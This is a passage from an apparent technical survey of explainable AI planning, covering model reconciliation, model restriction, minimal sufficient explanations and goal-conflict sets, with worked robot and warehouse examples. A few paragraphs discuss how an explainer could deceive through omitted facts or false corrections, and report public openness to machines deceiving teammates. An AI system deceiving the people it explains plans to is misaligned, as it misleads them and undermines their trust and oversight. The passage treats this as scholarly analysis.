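| All three | 4 | Optimal | Yes | Yes |

The arm rule is the only single correction that makes the robot's plan optimal, so it is the MCE. Once the listener knows that moving requires a tucked arm, the three-action plan no longer works, and the tuck action has a purpose.

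This explanation can stop working when the listener learns another true fact. Suppose the listener reads in the manual that the robot must also crouch, but does not learn that tucking the arm crouches the torso. In the listener's model, the robot now needs a separate crouch action, so the shortest plan has five actions and the robot's four-action plan seems impossible.

Two pairs of corrections avoid this problem. Once the listener learns the arm rule and the tuck effect, only the torso rule is left to learn, and learning it changes nothing because the listener already knows that tucking crouches the torso. Once the listener learns the torso rule and the tuck effect, only the arm rule is left, and the plan also satisfies it. No single correction is monotonic, so both pairs are MMEs.

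Both papers print the second pair, the torso rule and the tuck effect. It does not contain the MCE, and they use it to show that an MCE need not be part of an MME. This is correct for the pair they print, but the other MME does contain the MCE. A system that wanted to start with a short answer and add to it on request could give the arm rule first and the tuck effect afterwards. (The printed version of the torso rule names the move from location 2 to location 1, although the plan goes the other way. This must be a slip, because a rule about the return journey would leave the listener's three-action plan intact.)

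The two MMEs are equally long, but one explains the plan better. After learning the torso rule and the tuck effect, the listener thinks the robot could have crouched instead of tucking its arm, at the same cost. The robot's plan is then only tied for optimal, and the listener still doesn't know why the robot tucked its arm rather than just crouching. The arm rule explains this, whether on its own or with the tuck effect. Completeness guarantees only that the listener can find no better plan, not that they have a reason for every action.

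### Searching for the two minimal explanations

A program could test every subset this way, but each test requires finding an optimal plan in a different model, which is hard even for a single model. The number of subsets also doubles with each added difference. Chakraborti and colleagues give a search method for each of the two minimal explanations, and the methods start from opposite ends of the search space.

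The search for an MCE starts from the listener's model and moves towards the planner's:

1. Begin with the listener's model and no corrections.
2. Take the untested model with the fewest corrections and find the cost of its cheapest plan.
3. If the planner's plan has the same cost, stop and return the corrections made so far.
4. Otherwise, make a new model for each difference that remains by correcting that one difference. Discard any model that has already come up, and go back to step 2.

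The first explanation this search finds is as small as possible, because all smaller sets of corrections have already failed. The search always finds one, because correcting every difference turns the listener's model into the planner's. In the Fetch example, it first tests the uncorrected model, in which the three-action plan is better, and then tests single corrections until it reaches the arm rule, which takes two to four tests in total.

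To save time, the program first tries corrections to actions in the planner's plan or in the plan that currently has the lowest cost for the listener. Correcting any other action would leave both plans' costs, and so the difference between them, unchanged. Chakraborti and colleagues treat all corrections as equally important, but the same search works if a designer gives some of them a larger penalty, for example because they are harder to understand.

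The search for an MME starts from the planner's model and adds the listener's mistakes to it. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that can be left uncorrected with the plan still optimal, no matter which of them, if any, the listener later discovers. The MME consists of corrections to all the other mistakes.

With the Fetch robot, the search runs as follows:

1. With no mistakes put back, the robot's plan is optimal.
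2. The search puts back one mistake at a time. If the listener does not know the arm rule, the plan is still optimal, and the same is true of the torso rule. If the listener knows both rules but not the tuck effect, the plan fails. The search records that the explanation must include the tuck effect.
3. It then puts back both rules. The listener now knows only the tuck effect, the three-action plan is cheaper, and the robot's plan is no longer optimal.
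4. Every remaining combination leaves out the tuck effect, so the search skips them all.

The largest safe set therefore contains one mistake, either the arm rule or the torso rule, which gives the two MMEs. The search tests five of the eight models. One of the three it skips is the MCE, in which the listener knows only the arm rule. The plan is optimal in that model, but earlier tests have shown that it would not stay optimal.

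The MCE search can stop at its first success, while the MME search has to continue until it has tested or ruled out every combination. The MME search can still be faster when the plan depends on nearly every difference. Almost every mistake is then unsafe to leave uncorrected, so the MME search soon runs out of combinations to test, while the MCE search has to work through many small sets of corrections before it reaches one that is large enough.

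Chakraborti and colleagues also propose an approximate version of the MCE search that replaces the optimality test with three checks that take less computation. First, the planner's plan must work in the corrected model. Second, either its cost must be lower there than in the listener's original model, or the plan the listener expected must no longer work. Third, every action in the plan must produce something that a later action or the goal needs. The arm rule passes all three checks in the Fetch example. In general, though, the checks can accept an explanation that leaves some third plan with a lower cost than the planner's, because they compare the planner's plan only with the one the listener expected.

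### Mistakes that an explanation leaves in place

An explanation that corrects as little as possible leaves the listener's other mistakes in place and may even depend on them. The arm rule explains the Fetch plan only because two of the listener's other mistakes cancel out. The listener does not know that the torso must be down or that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The listener therefore accepts the right plan partly for the wrong reasons, and correcting only one of these mistakes can make the explanation fail.

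Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that scouts a damaged building for a commander outside, who still has the original floor plan. The collapse has opened some routes and blocked others with rubble. The robot takes a route that the commander's map shows as blocked, and rubble has closed the route the commander expected it to take. The robot explains only that its route is clear. This correction makes the plan optimal on the commander's map, so it is a minimally complete explanation (MCE). But the map still shows the other route as open, and the commander might send someone that way.

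In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could regard minimal explanations as "lies by omission", insofar as they rely on a person's false beliefs to stay short. They otherwise reserve the word "lie" for statements that the system knows to be false. The papers defend leaving things out by comparing it with how doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and how schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. The physics comparison is not very reassuring, because Newton's laws are accurate enough for nearly everything a school pupil will do, whereas the commander's map is wrong about a corridor that people may need today.

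Monotonicity, which is already part of the framework, partly answers this objection. After an MME, no true fact about the task can make the listener doubt the plan, so the explanation no longer depends on the listener staying ignorant. In the damaged building, a listener who learned that rubble had blocked the other route would only become more confident in the robot's choice.

But monotonicity guarantees only that the listener will keep accepting one plan for one task, and the remaining mistakes can still matter when the listener has to decide something else. Suppose the Fetch listener has received the printed MME (the torso rule and the tuck effect) and now has to plan the robot's next trip. Crouching and then moving looks like a good plan, but the robot cannot move with its arm out. A listener who had received only the arm rule would tuck the arm first, and the robot would move safely.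 The shorter explanation is therefore better for planning this trip, even though it lacks the monotonicity guarantee.

The other MME would also leave the listener unprepared for some tasks. If the next task began with the arm tucked and the torso raised, a listener who knew only the arm rule and the tuck effect would try to move at once and fail, because the torso has to be down. A listener with the printed MME would get this task right. Only the full-difference explanation prepares the listener for both tasks. How much an explanation should contain therefore depends on whether the listener only has to judge this plan or will keep working with the system. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with the second situation, in which a person and an assistive robot have to recover from problems together. It aims to reconcile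 everything the two know, instead of stopping once a plan looks optimal.

An explanation may leave some of the listener's false beliefs in place, but its corrections must agree with the planner's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues remark that without this requirement, the planner could deceive people by giving explanations that it knows are untrue. In the Fetch example, suppose that the system told the listener that putting down a block requires a tucked arm. This is false, but the three-action plan would no longer work in the listener's model, and the robot's plan would be optimal there. The false explanation makes one change to the listener's model, just like the MCE, and passes the same optimality test, so completeness and conciseness do not rule it out.

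Their book describes lying as the same search without the restriction to true corrections. The program then has many more possible changes to consider, so telling the truth may take less computation. They also report studies in which members of the public seemed open to a machine deceiving its teammates if this was guaranteed to help the team, but they doubt that a machine could give such a guarantee, since its sensors may be faulty or it may have overlooked something.

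"True" here means true according to the planner's model, which may be wrong. A listener who disagrees with a correction may know something the model lacks. RADAR, a decision-support system described in the book, allows for this. In a firefighting example, it tells a commander that someone must alert the fire chief before sending out large engines or rescuers. The commander accepts the rule for rescuers but rejects it for engines. RADAR then makes a new plan that follows the commander's version, and it has nothing to correct when the commander asks for an explanation of this plan.

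## Explaining a plan against a named alternative

A minimally complete explanation (MCE) has to make the planner's plan look at least as good as every alternative, including ones the listener has never thought of. When the listener asks "why not this other plan?", the question identifies the alternative that matters, so the explanation can leave out whatever concerns only the others. The system can either correct the listener's mistakes about that alternative or work out a plan that follows the listener's suggestion and show how it compares with the original.

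### Correcting the listener about one alternative

Sreedharan and colleagues adapt model reconciliation to named foils by relaxing the test that an explanation has to pass. Let *F* be the set of foils that the listener has raised. The explanation is then the smallest set of corrections *E* for which

C(π, *H* + *E*) ≤ C(π′, *H* + *E*) for every π′ in *F*.

The planner's plan π must also work in the corrected model. The inequality alone does not ensure this, because all failing plans have infinite cost and therefore tie. For example, if the Fetch listener asks about the three-action plan and hears only the torso rule, both plans seem to fail. This satisfies the inequality but does not justify the robot's plan.

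The listener can list the foils or describe what they have in common, for example "any plan that leaves the arm out". An MCE is the extreme case, in which *F* contains every possible plan. Explaining a plan against fewer foils never takes more corrections than an MCE, because after the MCE's corrections no alternative beats the plan, including the named foils.

The program can search for the answer as it would for an MCE, but with the new test. If the listener has spelled out a single foil in full, this test is much easier than the MCE test, because the program only has to follow two plans through the corrected model and compare their costs, instead of finding the cost of the cheapest plan. If the listener has only described the foils, the program still has to find the cheapest plan that fits the description.

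A made-up example shows how much naming a foil can shorten an explanation. A robot takes a 10-minute route. The listener believes that two faster routes are open, one taking 6 minutes and the other 8, but both are blocked. The listener is right about everything else.

- "Why not the route that costs 6?" needs one correction, that this route is blocked.
- "Why this route at all?" needs two corrections, because the robot's route looks best only when the listener knows that both of the others are blocked.

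The shorter explanation answers the listener's question but does not justify the robot's choice. The listener still believes that the route costing 8 is open, so the robot's route seems to cost 2 more than necessary. If the listener then asks about that cheaper route, the system has to give the second correction too, and the explanation is no longer shorter. Sreedharan and colleagues expect such exchanges and note that the explanation may take several steps as the listener raises more foils. If the listener does not ask, the system cannot tell whether they are satisfied or have concluded that the robot chose badly.

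Answering one foil at a time can take more corrections than a complete explanation. Suppose that both cheaper routes cross the same closed bridge, and that a fallen tree also blocks the route costing 6. The system can explain why it rejected that route by mentioning either the tree or the bridge. If it mentions the tree, it will still need to mention the bridge when asked about the other route, which makes two corrections. The closed bridge alone answers both questions and is also the complete explanation. A system that expects further questions therefore has a reason to prefer some short answers to others, even when they contain the same number of corrections.

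An explanation can also be more detailed when it addresses a named foil. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the system could trace the planner's plan and the alternative side by side to show the listener where they diverge. If the system must instead justify its plan against every possible alternative, it has no particular one to trace.

### Turning a question into a constraint

Corrections are only possible if the system has some idea of what the listener believes. Krarup and colleagues wanted a method that works without this. In their approach, model restriction, the system treats a question as a request to see a different plan:

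1. The user chooses a type of question from a menu and fills in the actions it concerns.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint and adds it to the task. Every plan for the new task is also a plan for the original task, and it satisfies the constraint.
3. The original planner solves the new task.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original task.
5. The user sees the two plans side by side, with the differences in colour and the cost of each.
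6. The user stops or asks another question, about either the original task or a restricted one.

Each type of question in the step 1 menu states its foil, which removes the ambiguity of a bare "why did it do that?" Krarup and colleagues based the types on questions that people asked in their study of planning videos, and divided each question into a fact and a foil. One participant, watching a family cross a river, asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and gave an explicit foil, that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. When a participant gave no foil, the researchers usually took it to be the opposite of the fact.

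| Question | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan use action A, rather than not using it? | 75 | A must not happen |
| Why does it use A in this state, rather than B? | 35 | B happens at that point instead of A |
| Why does it not use A? | 17 | A must happen |
| Why does A come before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 | The order of A and B is reversed |
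| Why does A happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 | A may happen only within the period |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 | A must happen, and only before or after the new limit |
| Why does A not happen within a certain period? | 2 | A must happen within the period, and may also happen at other times |

A planner normally accepts only a task, so the program has to write the user's constraint into the task as extra facts, preconditions, effects or goals. Krarup and colleagues call this a compilation. Their example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot can unload only at a shelf that either robot has set up, and it cannot set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. The two robots cannot be at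 the same shelf at the same time. Actions take time, and a plan with a shorter total duration is better.

In the original plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then drives on to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets. This takes 20.003 minutes. A user notices that Tom passes shelf 6 early on, while pallet 2 is sitting there, and asks why Tom does not load it. The program compiles the question as follows:

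1. It creates a new fact, *done*, which means "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6" and is false at the start.
2. It gives this loading action *a* an extra effect that makes *done* true, so that add(*a*′) = add(*a*) ∪ {*done*}.
3. It adds *done* to the goal *G*, so that *G*′ = *G* ∪ {*done*}.

Only the loading action makes *done* true, so every plan for the new task must include it. The planner finds one that takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer than the original. Both plans have 13 actions, and the first seven are identical. In the new plan, Tom then goes back to shelf 6, loads pallet 2 and takes it to shelf 1. Jerry, who is carrying pallet 1 to shelf 6, has to wait eleven minutes at shelf 5 until Tom is out of the way.

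To forbid an action, the program adds a fact that is true at the start and must be true at the end, and makes the action delete it. Since nothing can restore the fact, any plan that contains the action fails. A user might ask why Tom drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 when both shelves are ready and he has nothing left to do. When that move is forbidden, the planner returns the same 23.502-minute plan as before. The drive clears shelf 1 so that Jerry can unload there. For questions about time, the program adds a precondition that is true only during the chosen period.

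To replace an action at a particular moment, the program keeps the original plan up to that moment, carries out the user's action instead of the planned one, and plans again from the resulting state. Suppose the user asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 rather than loading pallet 2 at that moment. After the replacement, both robots are holding pallets and no shelf is ready. Neither robot can set up a shelf or put its pallet down, so the task is impossible. In the earlier question, Tom also had to load pallet 2, but the planner could choose when, and the plan took only three and a half minutes longer. Small changes in how the user specifies the foil can therefore produce very different answers.

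### When the constraint misses the point

A plan can satisfy a constraint without properly testing the suggestion behind it. One of Krarup and colleagues' questions is why Tom does not set up shelf 4. When required to include this action, the planner sends Tom on a detour to set up the shelf, then returns to much the same plan as before. No robot uses the shelf. The new plan takes 23.004 minutes. The extra three minutes come from the detour and are little evidence of whether shelf 4 could have been useful.

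Krarup and colleagues try to solve this with a stronger compilation, which tracks the consequences of the user's action and requires at least one of them to lead to a goal. The resulting plan takes about 29 minutes. Tom sets up shelf 4, later puts pallet 1 down there, picks it up again and carries it to shelf 6. Tom now has to set up the shelf before putting the pallet down there, but the plan would still work without setting up the shelf, putting the pallet down and picking it up again. Krarup and colleagues leave ruling out such redundant groups of actions to future work. They also question whether a suggestion should always have to serve the goal, since users may care about things the goal does not include.

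The planner can also produce a plan that doesn't answer a question about order. In one example, a user asks why Jerry delivers pallet 1 before pallet 2. In the new plan, Tom delivers pallet 1 and Jerry delivers only pallet 2. A user who wants Jerry to make both deliveries has to add that as another constraint.

### Comparing plans and asking again

The explanation should depend on how the new plan compares with the original. If the new plan is worse, the differences between the two should show why the original is better. If it is better, Krarup and colleagues think the system should say so and identify what improved. If each plan is better in some way, such as one having a lower cost and the other a shorter duration, the comparison should show the trade-off. If the planner finds no plan, their system reports only that it found none.

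Planners often have to settle for a plan that is good enough, and a constraint can steer them towards a better one, although it can't improve on an optimal plan because it only removes options. In tests with automatically generated questions, replacing a single action lowered one plan's cost of about 256 by nearly 85. A question can thus expose a weakness in the plan as well as in the listener's understanding, whereas model reconciliation assumes that the plan is optimal.

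Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a worse plan that follows the user's suggestion is only an example, and does not explain why every plan that follows the suggestion would be worse. If the planner had found the best plan under that constraint, the comparison would show that all such plans are worse, but the user would have to trust that it was the best. For tasks with durations and numerical quantities, which Krarup and colleagues deal with, no planner can guarantee in general that it will find the best plan.

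Their system also leaves much of the explaining to the user. It highlights which actions the planner added, removed or rescheduled and shows the two costs, but the user has to work out how the changed actions affect the cost and which actions depend on which others. In the warehouse example, the display shows that Jerry reaches shelf 6 eleven minutes later, but the user has to notice that Tom was in the way.

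The user can then ask about the new plan, adding a second constraint to the first, or return to an earlier version of the task and try something else. The versions form a tree with the original task at its root. By asking a series of questions, users can work toward requests that no single question type can express. For example, a user who thinks pallet 1 spends too long in transit cannot directly limit the time between loading and unloading, but can keep moving the two actions closer together without setting a limit in advance.

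The exchange can end with the user accepting the latest plan, going back to an earlier one, being persuaded that the original was right, or rejecting them all. Krarup and colleagues regard persuading the user that the original plan was right as the ideal form of explanation. The system cannot determine which of these outcomes has occurred because it has no information about what the user believes. Model restriction leaves the user to decide when an explanation is complete, whereas model reconciliation has a formal test for this.

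### What the two methods assume

Unlike model reconciliation, model restriction does not need an estimate of the listener's model or treat the planner's model as correct. It requires the user and the planner to use the same names for actions, facts and objects, so that the user can ask a question in terms the planner can process. It also needs a planner that can solve the altered task quickly enough for a conversation, and a user willing to study two plans.

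Model reconciliation and model restriction suit different kinds of confusion. In the three-route example, the listener falsely believes that a route is open, and model reconciliation corrects this by telling them it is blocked. Under model restriction, the system would require the robot to take that route, find no plan and report the failure, and the listener would still not know what was wrong with the route. The warehouse user may have the same model as the planner, and so no false beliefs to correct, but still be unable to work out what would happen if Tom loaded pallet 2. Model restriction shows them by producing a second plan in which he does.

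Model reconciliation and model restriction are both contrastive, but only model reconciliation minimises anything. Model restriction answers with an entire plan and does not pick out the shortest statement of why that plan is worse. Highlighting separates the seven unchanged actions in the warehouse from the rest, but the user still has to work through two delayed actions, four removed ones and four new ones.

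Krarup and colleagues say that model restriction could count as a special case of model reconciliation, in which the planner's model changes temporarily to include the user's constraint. In an earlier version of their paper, they called the method "a restricted form of model reconciliation" and assumed that the user and the planner agreed on the goal and, more or less, on what the actions do, and differed mainly in their constraints and preferences. In the published paper, they allow the user and the planner to disagree about the actions, the starting state and the goal as well, and say that the method is not explicitly model reconciliation.

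The comparison holds only in the broad sense that both methods change a model to resolve a disagreement. Corrections bring the listener's model closer to the planner's, whereas a restriction hypothetically changes the planner's model to fit the user's wish. For example, "Tom must load pallet 2" is a supposition, not a fact about the warehouse that anyone needs to learn. Krarup and colleagues also describe the two methods as complementary, which fits the examples better. A system could first tell the listener that a route is blocked and then show how long the best remaining detour would be.

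### Partial foils, continuous change and robot narratives

RADAR-X, one of the applications in Sreedharan and colleagues' book, extends RADAR, the decision-support system from the firefighting example. The user can name just part of an alternative, such as a few actions the plan should have contained, and the system explains why it chose its own plan instead. It also treats this partial foil as a clue to the user's unstated preferences and uses it to suggest other plans. For instance, a commander who asks why the plan does not use engines from a particular station may prefer that station for a reason missing from the planning model.

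This inference is useful but uncertain. The system should change the plan if the commander prefers the station, but correct the commander if they wrongly believe that its engines are closer. The commander could ask the same question for either reason, so the system cannot tell from the foil alone which response is right.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* applies the method of altering the task and replanning to systems with continuous change, such as a car that accelerates or a generator that burns fuel. The framework was first presented in 2020. Some of its questions, such as why an action happens so many times rather than fewer or whether the plan could be shorter, have no direct counterpart in Krarup and colleagues' list. An accompanying tool searches for the best contrasting plan by repeatedly changing the constraint and replanning, using bisection to narrow the range.

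When the planner finds no alternative, the framework also uses bounded reachability analysis, which checks whether any course of events within set limits could reach the goal. If none can, the system can report that the user's suggestion is impossible within those limits, rather than only that the planner failed. It does not identify which part of the task makes the suggestion impossible.

A robot may also need to compare two of its own plans. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) consider a robot asked to bring a drink. It can fetch tea from the microwave in 6 tasks, with a cost of 27 and an expected time of 27 seconds, or cola from the fridge in 8 tasks, with a cost of 59 and an expected time of 59 seconds. The robot counts a plan as better only if it is better on all three measures, so it prefers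 tea. If one plan had a lower cost and the other were faster, the robot would prefer neither, although a designer could give the measures different weights.

The program collects the robot's information about both plans, discards everything they share and turns the rest into text. The designer can choose how much detail to include. At the lowest level, the text covers only how the plans compare, for example that the tea plan is cheaper, faster and shorter. This is contrastive and brief, but it omits the reason, that the cola is further away. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared their program with an earlier one that describes each plan separately, and found that the new narratives used less information and took less time to communicate. These measurements of the text do not show whether people understood the robot's choice any better. The foil also comes from the robot, so the text would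 not answer the question of someone who wanted water.

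## Smallest sufficient reasons and smallest goal conflicts

In the Fetch and warehouse examples, every action has a known outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, a planner can only choose the action that does best on average, and it justifies that choice with a long sum of frequencies multiplied by rewards. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) proposed showing the user only the fewest terms needed to prove that the action is best. Other researchers have used logic to define the smallest explanation for listeners who lack some of the planner's knowledge and for users whose goals clash.

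### The fewest terms that keep an action best

A Markov decision process describes a task with uncertain outcomes. It lists the possible states and actions, gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and assigns a reward to each combination of state and action. The best action is the one with the highest expected total reward, including later rewards.

Let λᵢ be the expected number of times that outcome *i* will occur if the user takes the recommended action and continues in the best way afterwards, and let *r*ᵢ be the reward for that outcome. The action's expected value is then the sum of the terms λᵢ*r*ᵢ. An explanation *E* states some of these terms and leaves out the rest. To test whether the stated terms are enough, the program gives every omitted outcome the lowest reward of its kind, *m*ᵢ, and computes

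V(*E*) = (sum of λᵢ*r*ᵢ over the stated terms) + (sum of λᵢ*m*ᵢ over the omitted terms).

The other actions keep their actual expected values. If V(*E*) is at least as high as all of them, the explanation is sufficient. A minimal sufficient explanation is a sufficient one with the fewest terms. (Khan and colleagues accept a tie in one formula and require a strictly higher value in another.)

Suppose a courier can take a motorway or a back road. Arriving on time scores 100 points and arriving late scores 0. A damaged parcel scores −40 and an intact one scores 0. On the motorway, the courier arrives on time in 90 per cent of cases and the parcel stays intact in 95 per cent. On the back road, the courier arrives on time in 55 per cent of cases and never damages the parcel, so the expected value is 55. The terms in the motorway's expected value are as follows.

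| Outcome | Frequency | Value if stated | Value if omitted | Gain from stating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Late | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parcel intact | 0.95 | 0 | −38 | 38 |
| Parcel damaged | 0.05 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The motorway's true value is 88. With no terms stated, the formula gives −40. Stating how often the courier arrives on time raises this to 50, which is still below the back road's 55 because the parcel might be damaged. Adding how often the parcel stays intact raises it to 88, so the minimal sufficient explanation has two terms. If the courier arrived on time by the back road in only 40 per cent of cases, that road's value would be 40 and the first term would be enough.

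Khan and colleagues' program ranks the terms by the gain from stating them and selects them in order, largest gain first, until the total is high enough. The gains add up, so no other set of the same number of terms could have a higher total. The explanation stays the same if a designer adds a constant to all the rewards or multiplies them by a positive number.

Khan and colleagues tested this method on a system that recommends pairs of university courses and on one that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. The course explanations needed one or two of four possible terms, and the handwashing explanations needed between two and six of 19. Explanations needed more terms when the best two choices were closer in value. In the course system, the second-best choice was worth on average 46 per cent as much as the best when the explanation needed one term, and 81 per cent as much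 when it needed two.

The definition compares the recommended action with its rivals, but it does not limit the explanation to the terms on which that action does better. The courier's explanation for taking the motorway includes the 95 per cent chance of an intact parcel, even though the parcel is more likely to arrive intact by the back road. A direct comparison would cite only punctuality, since the motorway gains 35 points on punctuality and loses only 2 through damage.

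The proof also depends on the rivals' expected values, which the explanation leaves out. One of the course explanations says that the recommended pair leads to completing all six courses by the final term about 0.86 times, "which is as high as any other action". The program uses this phrase whenever the frequency is the highest but less than twice the next highest. A student could fairly reply that another pair might be just as good. When students tried the system, they repeatedly asked why one action was better than another, especially when they preferred the other one. Khan and colleagues extended the program to give the same terms for the action the student preferred. In the courier example, the extended program would show 0.90 beside 0.55 for punctuality, and would also show that the second term favours the back road.

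Khan and colleagues want explanations to be sufficient so that designers can check the model, and minimal so that users have less to read. They are willing to relax either requirement for a particular audience. But their definition does not refer to what the user already knows, so a first-year student and an experienced adviser would get the same explanation.

### The premises that a listener lacks

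*A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) includes the listener by restating model reconciliation in logic. It represents what the planner knows and what the listener believes as two sets of logical statements, called knowledge bases. The planner's knowledge base entails a statement φ, meaning that φ must be true if everything in the knowledge base is true, but the listener's does not. An explanation is a set of statements from the planner's knowledge base that entails φ and, once the listener accepts it, makes the listener's knowledge base entail φ too. The preferred explanation has the lowest cost.

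The paper has an abstract example with letters for statements, which one can fill in as follows. The planner knows four things:

- the bridge is icy;
- the lorry is heavy;
- lorries may not cross an icy bridge;
- heavy lorries may not cross an icy bridge.

The system can prove that the lorry may not cross, but the listener knows only that the bridge is icy. To explain the conclusion, the system could add either the general rule about lorries or both the fact that this lorry is heavy and the rule about heavy lorries. Both proofs are irreducible, but the first needs one new statement and the second needs two.

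Vasileiou and colleagues suggest three measures of cost: the number of statements in the proof, the number that are new to the listener, and the total length of the statements. The general rule has the lowest cost on all three here, but the measures can rank other proofs differently. For example, a proof with three statements, two of which the listener already knows, has fewer new statements than a proof with two statements that are both new, but it has more statements overall. Counting only new statements fits the idea that an explanation fills a gap in the listener's knowledge, but a listener who has forgotten the relevant facts may need the whole proof.

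None of these measures excludes an explanation that merely repeats the conclusion. If the planner's knowledge base contained "this lorry may not cross" as a separate statement, that statement would prove itself, and no explanation could be shorter. Vasileiou and colleagues compare such answers to a parent's "because I said so". They consider these answers acceptable in some cases, such as when the listener lacks a fact, but a designer who wants to avoid them in other cases needs another rule.

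A logical explanation can also include rules that a person would probably take for granted, because a formal knowledge base has to spell them out. In one of the paper's examples, the listener does not know about the action that switches a generator off. The explanation includes the action's precondition and effect, along with the rules that nothing else can produce this effect and that nobody can switch the generator on and off at the same moment. Vasileiou and colleagues intend to present explanations in ordinary language and pictures, not as formulas.

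#### When new statements contradict old beliefs

Suppose another listener knows that the bridge is icy but believes that the lorry is not heavy. The general rule about lorries does not affect this belief. The other explanation contradicts it, so the listener would have to give it up. If KB is the listener's knowledge base and ε is the explanation, the updated knowledge base is

(KB ∪ ε) \ γ,

where γ is a set of old statements whose removal makes the rest consistent. Vasileiou and colleagues remark that γ should intuitively be as small as possible, but they do not require this.

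The system has to handle contradictions because, in classical logic, a contradictory set of statements entails everything. If the system told this listener only that the lorry is heavy, both "the lorry may not cross" and "the lorry may cross" would follow from the contradiction. A search for the smallest explanation could then wrongly accept that statement as sufficient. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, avoid the problem by removing an irreducible set of conflicting beliefs from the listener's knowledge base before they look for an explanation. Their program would delete "the lorry is not heavy" even if the final explanation didn't mention weight.

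Under most theories of belief revision, someone who learns something that conflicts with their old beliefs should keep as many of those beliefs as possible. Vasileiou and colleagues instead minimise what the system adds. One new statement that overturns ten beliefs would therefore count as a smaller explanation than two that overturn none, although the listener might find it much harder to accept. In the planning form of model reconciliation, deleting a false belief counts as a correction, so an explanation that overturns ten beliefs would not count as short.

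The logical form also helps explain why learning another true fact can undo an explanation. In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when more are added. Once the listener's knowledge base implies that no shorter plan exists, new statements cannot undo that conclusion unless the listener has to give up old ones. But to show that a plan works, the knowledge base only has to leave the plan possible, and one more true statement can rule it out. This happened when the Fetch listener learned the torso rule after the arm rule.

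### Goals that cannot all be met

Sometimes a user wants more from a plan than any plan can provide. In oversubscription planning, the planner has too little time, money or fuel to achieve every goal. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes such a task as having hard goals, which every plan must achieve, soft goals, which a plan may leave out, and a limit on total cost. If the user asks why the plan does not achieve some set of goals A, *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) answers by naming the sets of goals that achieving A would exclude. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues) uses plan properties, which are features that a plan either has or lacks. One property entails another if every plan with the first also has the second.

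Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use two kinds of minimal set in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but that becomes achievable if any one goal is dropped. A minimal correction set is a set of goals that can be dropped to make all the remaining goals achievable together, where dropping only some of them would not be enough.

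In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both take up the evening, so the parent cannot do both. Shopping does not interfere with either. The only minimal unsolvable subset is {cooking, match}, and the minimal correction sets are {cooking} and {match}. (The paper's running text prints the unsolvable subset as two separate sets of one goal each. This must be a misprint, since the parent can do either one alone.)

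A parent whose plan includes the match might ask how to find time to cook dinner, and the system would answer that they must skip the match. This answer is contrastive because it shows what the parent would give up for the alternative, and it is more informative than reporting that the planner found no plan. But it identifies only the goals that conflict, not the fact about the world that makes them conflict. Parents who did not know that the match was in the evening would still be puzzled, and would need a correction to their model of the task. The answer also treats the limits as fixed. Hiring someone to drive the children might solve the problem too, but a minimal correction set can only remove goals.

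### From reasons for failure to possible changes

By hitting-set duality, the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsolvable subsets, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of those sets. Vasileiou and colleagues trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which applied it to finding faults in a system.

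Dropping a goal never makes the others harder to achieve, so a set of goals is solvable exactly when it has no unsolvable subset. To make an unsolvable set solvable, the user must therefore remove at least one goal from every unsolvable subset.

Suppose that the parent also wants to visit a friend in the evening. There is time for both cooking and the visit, but the match leaves no time for either. There are now two minimal unsolvable subsets, {cooking, match} and {match, visit}. Removing the match resolves both conflicts. If the parent keeps the match, cooking and the visit must both be removed. The minimal correction sets are therefore {match} and {cooking, visit}. Although they differ in size, both are minimal because putting back any removed goal would make the task unsolvable again.

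A system can therefore work out the smallest changes that would resolve a goal conflict from the smallest reasons for it, but only if it has found all of those reasons. Suppose the current plan includes shopping, cooking and the visit, and the parent asks why it leaves out the match. Either "because you are cooking" or "because you are visiting your friend" is a sufficient answer, since each activity alone excludes the match. But a parent who heard only the first answer and cancelled dinner would still have no time for the match. The answer to "how can I fit it in?" is to give up both cooking and the visit. Fouilhé and colleagues treat "why not?" and "how?" as separate questions, and base their answers to the first on unsolvable subsets and to the second on correction sets.

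#### Using the duality to find a short proof

Vasileiou and colleagues use the same duality to find the smallest logical explanation. Their worked example is abstract as well, but one can read it as a fault in a machine. The planner knows that the pump or the valve is broken. It also knows that a broken valve would lower the pressure and set off an alarm, and that neither has happened. So the pump must be broken. The listener knows only that the pressure is normal. The search then goes as follows:

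1. The program tries an empty explanation, which does not prove that the pump is broken.
2. It finds that if the listener never learned what a broken valve does to the pressure or the alarm, nothing else the planner knows would complete the proof. Every explanation must therefore include at least one of these two rules. The program tries the pressure rule, which is not enough.
3. It finds that no proof is possible without the statement that the pump or the valve is broken, so every explanation must include that too.
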